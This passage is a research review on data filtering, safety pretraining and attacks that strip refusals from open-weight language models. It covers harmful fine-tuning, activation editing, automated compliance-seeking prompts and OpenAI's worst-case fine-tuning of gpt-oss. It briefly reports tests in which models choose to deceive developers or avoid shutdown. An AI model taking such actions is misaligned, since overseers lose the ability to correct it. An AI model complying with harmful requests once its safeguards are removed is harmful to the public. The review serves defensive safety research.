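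No version withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts in the prompt, probably because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and the abstracts supply knowledge that the filter withheld. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles alone could disable circuit breaking, so the combined attack may not require fine-tuning on hazardous text, though the researchers did not separately report Wikipedia fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.

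How serious this gap is depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the same tool without the model. A model could still help by explaining a difficult paper or connecting several papers. Each question in this test could be answered from a single abstract, so the test is a weak measure of that kind of help.

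The gap can even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give trusted users a model connected to a database of sensitive biology and withhold the database from everyone else.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that keeps or drops whole documents can discard a lot of harmless text because of a few words, or leave hazardous sentences in documents that are mostly harmless. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents that contained only occasional French phrases.

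In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recount this example and propose filtering individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They tried to prevent the models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology.

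A small classifier first rates how likely each token is to be medical, taking into account the text on both sides. The word "virus", for instance, might belong to medicine or to computer security. During pretraining, the loss leaves out the medical tokens:

loss = −Σ mₜ × log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens xₜ of a document, and mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In a magazine article about greenhouses that briefly mentions food poisoning, the model is trained to predict the sentences on greenhouses but not the words about the illness. Those words remain in the text as context for predicting later tokens. A stricter version, which Rathi and Radford call removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

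In a comparison of filters at different strengths on models with 521 million weights, filtering tokens damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did for the same loss of medical ability.

To measure the effect, they estimated how much pretraining compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. The largest filtered models had used over 7,000 times that much compute with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering. Both ratios grew with model size. The 7,000 figure probably relies on extrapolation, because the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, assuming compute grows with the square of model size. Medical exam scores are more direct evidence. The filtered 1.8-billion-weight models scored around chance on two exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and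 medicine.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to reach this point as the model unlearned with RMU, and the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. Token removal therefore took almost nine times as many tokens to reverse as document filtering.

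The small advantage of document filtering over RMU seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where circuit breaking failed early and the filtered models resisted tampering for 10,000 steps. The choice of measure may explain part of the discrepancy, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, long before it has learned enough facts to answer test questions. The models and filters also differed. In both studies, filtering was harder to reverse than changes made after pretraining, but the size of the difference varied.

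A model can learn to refuse questions on a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model pretrained with token removal declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model pretrained with document filtering did worse, declining ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can learn to refuse whenever the text looks unfamiliar. A developer could therefore combine filtering with refusal training, and an attacker who removed the refusals would still get mostly wrong answers on the filtered subject.

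### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering keeps a subject out of the training data but does not train the model against it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further by adding false biology to the annealing data. They had a language model rewrite the papers in the forget set, either with errors that a layperson would not notice or as near-nonsense. Neither version clearly improved on filtering alone, and the false texts often raised the models' scores on the biosecurity tests. The researchers suspect that the texts familiarized the models with biological language, which helped them exploit clues in the answer options.

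Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a simpler method that did add resistance. They also used medicine as the stand-in, and pretrained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. They then used the most medical quarter of the removed text to train the models in the opposite direction. After every 50 ordinary steps came one suppression step:

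ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × ∇L(remaining text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × ∇L(medical text)

Here θ is the weights, η is the learning rate and c is the strength of the suppression. ∇L is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases the loss fastest. The ordinary step therefore makes the text more predictable to the model, and the suppression step makes medical text less predictable. Training programs smooth these updates with running averages of earlier ones, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for the two kinds of step.

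Using separate averages was important. With shared averages, a model looked much worse at medicine after pretraining, but nearly all of the extra drop disappeared within the first few steps of an attack. Sharing the averages also did far more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the document-filtered model but used no suppression on the token-filtered one.

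| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering + RMU | Document filtering + suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression raised the number of tokens to 20 times that of document filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, whereas RMU added little at any size. Suppression had almost no effect on how well the largest model predicted general text. It increased the loss on biology questions slightly more than document filtering alone did.

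Token filtering worked less well here than in Rathi and Radford's own tests. It roughly doubled the number of tokens needed at 1.03 billion weights, while they found an almost ninefold difference at 1.8 billion. The gap may be due to their larger models, since token filtering improved with size in both studies, or to the different filter settings.

All these amounts are small. Even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of what the largest model saw in pretraining, and less than 1% of the text in the main attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models. Every model in the table reached the unfiltered model's level during Glarou and Jaggi's attack. Their target was again the ability to predict medical papers, so the token counts do not measure how much text it takes to restore usable medical knowledge.

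They also tracked the models on medical exam questions during a longer attack, which used 0.08% as many tokens as pretraining. At the end, the suppressed models still did worse than those with document filtering alone, as a defender would want, but they no longer did worse than the token-filtered models. Glarou and Jaggi suggest applying suppression on top of token filtering, which they have not yet tested.

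## The same filtering applied to harmful behavior

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving toxic and harmful text out of the training data keeps a model from behaving harmfully, much as leaving out biology papers can keep it ignorant of biology. Filtering alone made their models, which had 1.7 billion weights, slightly less safe. They got better results by rewriting harmful text and adding examples of refusal.

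### Filtering, rewriting and adding

Maini and colleagues rated web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. They used two automatic raters and kept the higher score, so as to miss as little harmful text as possible. What they did next depended on the score:

- Text that scored 0 stayed in the training data unchanged.
- A language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the harm. For example, a page displaying a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about this history. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.
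- Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and gives a reason. The researchers also had a model turn these dialogues into articles about ethics, which they call moral education.

They also inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe text, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harm. When the finished model writes a reply, a search procedure repeatedly discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

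All the models then received the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal, and afterward nearly all harmful requests failed on every model. The models differed only after the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics, harmless data of a kind that can weaken refusals. The table shows the attack success rate after this step. From the third row on, each row adds to the data of the row above.

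| Pretraining data | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning markers added | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point increase from filtering is small for a comparison of two models, but *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) later found the same pattern. It compared four models of the same size before instruction tuning, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. The two teams overlap and used the same datasets, so this is not independent confirmation.

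The 8.4% figure comes from harmless fine-tuning only. Maini and colleagues did not report fine-tuning their models on harmful examples, which is what an attacker would do. The search procedure also cannot stop someone who has the weights, because they control how the model generates text.

### Attacks on the filtered model

In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of these instruction-tuned models, one with unfiltered pretraining data and one with data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, making five passes through the data (1,218 steps of 16 examples each). They used both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

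They then tested the models on 250 other harmful requests. The judge used a modified version of StrongREJECT that rated how correct an answer was instead of how convincing.

On average, versions of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than versions of the unfiltered one. The filtered versions were also substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, which show the model examples of the desired behavior before the request. General ability was about the same in both.

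This attack was about an eighth as long, in both steps and examples, as the main attack on the models trained without biology papers. The filter for harmful text gave little protection against this shorter attack, while the biology filter still had some effect after the longer one.

The appendix doesn't specify whether the filtered model was trained on only the safest text or on the full mixture with rewritten pages and refusals. If it was the full mixture, the result would be evidence against the whole training recipe, not just filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that these models are small and larger ones may behave differently.

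Of two other defenses, circuit breaking was effective on these models, although it had failed against harmful fine-tuning when Tamirisa and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The other, training the models to answer harmful requests with plausible but wrong information, was largely ineffective.

### Toxic text that makes later training easier

Filtering toxic text out of training data makes a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognizing it, according to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). A filter that removed about 9% of one large collection reduced toxic output by about 18% on average across three measures, but reduced the model's ability to identify toxic text by only 1%.

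Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether a model's ability to recognize toxicity helps a developer suppress it later. They pretrained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the overlap for concept i as

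entanglement(i) = max over all other concepts j of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose toxicity lies along (1, 0) and a harmless concept along (0.8, 0.6). Their entanglement is 0.8. Suppressing the toxicity direction reduces the harmless concept to (0, 0.6), so the model loses part of that concept too. In a small artificial model, a concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. In the larger models, simple probes detected toxicity somewhat more accurately after training that included 4chan text.

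The table shows how toxic the models' replies were on a scale from 0 to 100, according to an automatic rating service. Steering shifts the activations away from toxicity while the model runs.

| Method used after pretraining | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
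| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with toxic data started out more toxic than the clean one but improved more under every method. Strong steering also damaged it more, raising its loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, so it is fairer to compare weak steering of this model with strong steering of the clean one. Weak steering left less toxicity (16.3 compared with 19.8) and did less damage, with a loss of 2.65 compared with 2.88. For steering, the benefit of including toxic data peaked at around 10%.

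The evidence on deliberate attacks is more limited. Li, Chen and colleagues used 200 harmful requests to test an automated search for text that makes a model comply. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with toxic data, a gap that chance could explain. Without steering, the rates were 80% and 82%. The experiments suggest that some toxic data makes it easier for a developer to add a safeguard, but they don't show that the safeguard is harder to remove. Anyone with the weights can run the model without steering.

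### One choice or a thousand facts

O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation for why filtering worked for biology but not for harmful behavior. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small part of its training data, but a propensity, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge. They therefore expect filtering to provide a lasting safeguard against unwanted knowledge but not against unwanted propensities.

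Suppose a model will either comply with all of 1,000 harmful requests or refuse them all. One bit is enough to specify its behavior. Now suppose a model lacks 1,000 independent facts, each with four equally likely answers. Each fact carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so an attacker has to supply 2,000 bits to restore them.

An attacker who teaches the model k of these facts can expect it to score

accuracy = 25% + 75% × k / 1,000

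because it still has to guess the rest. Teaching it 100 facts raises the score from 25% to only 32.5%, and getting halfway to a perfect score takes 500. By contrast, 100 examples of compliance were enough for Yang and colleagues to remove refusals on subjects that their examples did not cover.

The same reasoning explains why ten general biology examples could largely undo RMU. If the 2,000 bits are still in the weights, the attacker only has to reverse the shared change that suppresses them.

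It also suggests why filtering can't remove compliance. A model learns to answer requests by training on ordinary instructions and conversations, most of which are harmless, so filtering out harmful text leaves this tendency in place. The filtering may also deprive the model of examples that would help it recognize what to refuse.

### Where the example simplifies

Refusal in a real model takes more than one bit, because the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and several directions in its activations can control the decision. The number of bits also doesn't convert directly into a number of training steps, because a training example can carry far more information than the model learns from it.

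The assumption that the facts are independent matters most. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested it in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, using models with 135 million weights. They counted a statement as harmful only if it started from a bad effect and named a drug that produces it. They counted warnings that a drug has a bad effect as harmless.

When the researchers removed every harmful statement but kept the warnings, the models could still work backward from the warnings. After fine-tuning on harmless data, they answered 43.2% of the harmful requests. Removing every mention of bad effects brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

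A thousand related facts can therefore contain much less than 2,000 bits of independent information, and if a filter leaves the premises in the data, a model may still be able to infer the conclusions. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents on a broad range of topics, probably including many of the premises. A narrower filter would discard less of the useful text, but a model could more easily infer the facts that were removed.

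### Testing the explanation

O'Brien and colleagues call their explanation speculation, and the experiments behind it differ in more than the type of safeguard. The biology models had 6.9 billion weights and no instruction tuning, and were tested with multiple-choice questions on a specialist subject. The models from Maini and colleagues had 1.7 billion weights and instruction tuning, and were tested with requests on many subjects.

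The filter for harmful text may also have missed more of its target. Technical terms make virology papers fairly easy to find, but harmful text has no such vocabulary and appears in many kinds of documents. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to pretrain the same model once with each filter and run equally strong attacks on both versions.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to matching the models. It studies a propensity in models with 6.9 billion weights and uses the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as its baseline. The test describes a situation to an AI assistant and offers a choice between an acceptable action and one that serves the AI's own ends, for example by deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

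They compared the unfiltered model with two others. One was trained on data that contained little discussion of AI, and the other was trained with additional invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of its training text. The table gives the share of questions on which each model, before any instruction tuning, chose the unacceptable action.

| Pretraining data | Questions matched by the invented documents | Other questions |
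|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Good examples added, no filtering | 9% | 6% |

Filtering changed this propensity, so it does not work only for knowledge. Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, which agrees with the results of Maini and colleagues. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a weak preference for acceptable actions, and the added examples produced a strong one.

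Part of the difference survived identical instruction and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the unfiltered model then chose the unacceptable action 34% of the time, and the model with good examples 9%. The test measures choices between two actions, not refusals. The figures show that pretraining data can shape a propensity, but the explanation from O'Brien and colleagues is about whether the result withstands tampering, and nobody had attacked these models.

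### Refusal built in during pretraining

Developers could also teach refusal during pretraining instead of adding it afterward. Sam and colleagues studied when to start by training models on 600 billion tokens and introducing the rewritten text and refusal dialogues at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all.

With ordinary text generation, the models that started seeing safety examples after 20% or 60% of training were generally the safest. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at around 20% worked best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language before it learns what to refuse. Timing was confounded with quantity because models that started later also saw fewer safety examples, but more examples did not consistently make a model safer.

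Li, Tang and colleagues instead trained a model to check its own text. They split the pretraining documents into short segments and inserted a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each. They put an end-of-text marker after each "unsafe" verdict, so the model learns to stop there. They trained the model, which has 1.7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens and compared it with SafeLM, the released model from Maini and colleagues.

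After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 7.0% for the self-checking model and above 75% for SafeLM, even though SafeLM was trained with the full recipe of filtering, rewriting and refusals. With its search procedure added, SafeLM's rate was still above 60%. The original tests had used only harmless fine-tuning, so they did not measure the effect of harmful examples.

The self-checking model did well only because the test assumed a company controlled both fine-tuning and text generation. The company mixed about 30 of its own training examples into the customer's data and made the model begin each reply with a verdict. When the researchers removed both measures, as anyone with the weights could, the attack success rate rose from 7.0% to 79.5%. After harmless fine-tuning, it rose from 0% to 20.8%. Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve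 the problem for open-weight models.

Results are less uniform for attacks that need no training. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) found that editing activations made the version with only filtered data lose refusals, while the version with the full recipe lost the fewest of the safety-pretrained versions. They used only 50 harmful requests per model, so small differences between versions mean little.

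*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports less encouraging results for SafeLM and two other open-weight models. Harmful responses increased substantially in tests with altered prompts and altered activations, even though some of the safeguards were meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning. The success of altered prompts fits the earlier finding that refusal often depends on the first few tokens of a reply. The paper recommends that developers test prompts, activations and weights before releasing a model.

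## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

The models in the filtering studies had at most 6.9 billion weights, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion. Training it took about 135 times as much compute as pretraining one of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone with the weights could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company removed the model's refusals and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The paper argues that a released model's refusal rate is a poor guide to its dangers, because a determined attacker will alter the model first.

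### The safeguards in gpt-oss

OpenAI gave gpt-oss both kinds of protection, refusal training and data filtering. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI filtered the pretraining text for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half, but they don't report how much text the filters removed. The halving alone could hardly keep a model from learning what those datasets contain. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has an even chance of being dropped, the chance that all ten are dropped is about one in a thousand.

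After pretraining, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and to resist prompts designed to get around its refusals. The model replied unsafely to known prompts of this kind at most about 2% of the time. In harder tests that resembled real conversations, the share of safe replies ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the subject. Wallace and colleagues mention training against tampering, such as TAR, only as something that future releases may need.

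### The simulated attacker

The attacker in this test is much better equipped than those in the earlier cases. Wallace and colleagues assume the attacker has technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

That last assumption depends more on expertise and data than on the price of computing. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6.3 million at the $3 hourly rental price assumed earlier for the *Deep Ignorance* attack. That is also a seven-figure sum, though it excludes staff, data and preliminary experiments. Wallace and colleagues don't report the cost of their own training runs or how much of it went into removing refusals.

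### Removing the refusals

To remove the refusals, OpenAI continued the model's reinforcement learning but rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%. After minor changes to the training settings, the model kept its ability on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The result agrees with the experiments on smaller models, in which fine-tuning on a hundred or fewer harmful examples removed most refusals. It doesn't show whether so little fine-tuning would have been enough to remove gpt-oss's refusals, because Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training methods and didn't look for the smallest attack that would work.

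### Raising biological ability

The researchers then trained the model to search the web while reasoning and to solve specialist biology problems. They measured the effect with four tests:

- Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that people usually pick up in a laboratory or from colleagues.
- Gryphon Free Response asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat.
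- ProtocolQA asks the model to fix errors in published laboratory protocols.
- TroubleshootingBench does the same with protocols that experts wrote down from their own work and that are not available online.

The paper presents the scores in charts. The models' scores in the table come from an online summary by Papernotes, also titled *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, so they are less reliable than figures from the researchers themselves. The expert scores come from OpenAI. Most are high standards, such as the score of an 80th-percentile expert, rather than averages.

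| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Refusals removed | 67.0% | 62.5% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Refusals removed, browsing | 75.4% | 66.9% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Refusals removed, browsing, specialist training | 75.7% | 71.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open) | 68.7% | 74.4% | 23.8% | 18.4% |
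| Kimi K2 (open) | 74.6% | 66.6% | 15.4% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 Thinking (open) | 67.8% | 76.8% | 22.1% | 16.7% |
| OpenAI o3 (closed), refusals removed, browsing | 76.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% | 32.2% |
| Experts | 80% | about 20% | 54% | 36.4% |

The values in the table fit Wallace and colleagues' written comparisons, with one exception. Wallace and colleagues write that the fully trained gpt-oss is one point ahead of o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but o3 is ahead in both the table and the model card.

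Removing refusals made a large difference only on Gryphon Free Response, the one test with openly dangerous questions. The original model scored zero there because it declined to answer. Removing refusals accounts for 62.5 (87%) of the 71.5 points that the whole attack added. On the other three tests, which use harmless questions as proxies, removing refusals changed the score by at most four points and lowered it on two of them.

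Browsing then added an average of 4.2 points across the four tests, and specialist training added another 2.2. Wallace and colleagues likewise attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and the removal of refusals. They report margins of error of several points on some tests, so most of the gains from specialist training could be due to chance. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model brought no further improvement.

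The attacked model remained well below the expert standard at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had added training data for this skill. It far exceeded the experts on Gryphon Free Response, as did every other model in the table when it answered. Good written answers about biological threats are therefore weak evidence that a model can help when an experiment goes wrong.

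### Raising cyber ability

The cyber experiments measure how far extra training can raise an ability that was already accessible. They show little about how well safeguards hold, because the attacker had little to undo. The original model never refused on the cyber tests, and the pretraining filters mainly targeted biosecurity and related hazards.

Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking contests and tested it on a separate set written for professionals. Its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that it was three points below o3's. No model completed any of five exercises in emulated computer networks without help.

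Browsing contributed almost nothing. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found useful information that way in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and trouble with software tools. Other methods of improving the score, including letting the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most four points.

An attacker could also simply try many times. The researchers estimated the benefit with the formula

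success rate after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The exponent α is below 1 if attempts tend to fail for the same reasons. With p = 0.1, ten attempts succeed 65% of the time if α is 1, but only 28% if α is 0.5. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional puzzles. Wallace and colleagues consider this feasible for a well-funded attacker who searches open-source code for flaws, but think it would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

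### The missing unfiltered twin

The test clearly shows that fine-tuning removed almost all of the refusal safeguard, because the refusal rate was near zero afterward. A similarly clear result for knowledge would require a comparison model trained the same way on unfiltered data, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI would have had to repeat the whole training run to produce one.

As a rough substitute, Wallace and colleagues used o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scored similarly on general science and mathematics tests and whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. They removed its refusals with the same training data and expected it to outperform gpt-oss in biology, but the two models scored about the same. The similar biology scores are more striking because o4-mini seems to have more factual knowledge in general. In the model card, it answered 23% of short factual questions correctly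 without browsing, compared with 17% for gpt-oss-120b.

Halving the biology data therefore seems to have done little to reduce gpt-oss's ability on these tests. However, the comparison may not be evidence about the filters at all, because Wallace and colleagues say only that o4-mini's biology data was not halved. OpenAI may have filtered hazardous text out of o4-mini's data too. The two models also differ in other ways that could hide an effect.

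Nobody can therefore calculate a recovered fraction for gpt-oss's knowledge. Even with o4-mini as the twin, an attack would have almost no effect to reverse.

The attack also wasn't designed to restore missing knowledge. Reinforcement learning works with replies the model already produces, so it is better at drawing out an ability than at teaching many new facts. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their filtered models on the withheld papers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that adding back the filtered documents could raise the scores further, but they take the o4-mini result as a hint that more biology text would not bring quick gains.

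Browsing also makes the final scores harder to interpret, because a model trained on filtered data can look up what it lacks, much as the *Deep Ignorance* models could use facts supplied in the prompt. The scores reflect both the information in gpt-oss's weights and what it can find online, so one can't tell from them whether the filters kept any particular fact out of the weights.

### Why OpenAI released the model

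OpenAI based its case for release on how capable the model was without its refusals, not on whether the refusals would survive fine-tuning. It measured that capability in two ways.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, sets a level called "High" for dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful additional help in creating known threats. OpenAI had placed o3 below this level, and gpt-oss performed worse than o3 on most tests after the attack. An internal advisory group concluded that even the attacked model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

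OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so the comparison probably understates how dangerous the other models could become. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. Averaged across these, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

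The second argument depended partly on models released during the testing. OpenAI had begun by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and the model card cites their scores as the reason that gpt-oss does not significantly advance the state of the art. Wallace and colleagues warn that, under this reasoning, a series of releases could each add only a little and still bring open-weight models to a dangerous level, so they recommend judging the absolute risk as well.

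### The outside review

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. METR lists eight as implemented, including five of the six it considered most urgent, but says OpenAI counted nine. Among the changes, OpenAI corrected an early version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, then reran the models. At METR's request, OpenAI also reported more clearly which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability.

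METR's main unresolved criticism is that OpenAI has not published the scores that would place a model at the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. The omission matters because o3 had already beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but they can't check how close either model was to High.

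The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request.

METR points out that OpenAI's threat model excludes a scenario in which a biology company retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result. A less capable attacker with fewer resources could then start from that model. The attacker's own budget would matter less, as it already does for people who download models with the refusals edited out.

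### Tests and models since then

Other researchers have tested data filtering more directly in open-weight models that learn from DNA and protein sequences. Developers of these models leave dangerous material, such as the sequences of certain pathogens, out of the training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the models' inner layers and that common techniques, including fine-tuning, can recover it. Filtering therefore can't be assumed to have worked, although these results may not apply to a language model such as gpt-oss.

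SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026) used prompts to test whether 52 open and closed models declined dangerous biology requests and answered harmless ones. On the requests that models should decline, the models' results differed by more than 90 percentage points. The test compared the models as their developers released them, not after an attack on the weights.

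The most capable models have since far surpassed o3. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two prerelease versions of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 with the company's biological content filter switched off. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. A model that scores below o3 is therefore no longer near the frontier, and the 2025 result does not show that more capable open-weight models are safe. Wallace and colleagues had already warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level.
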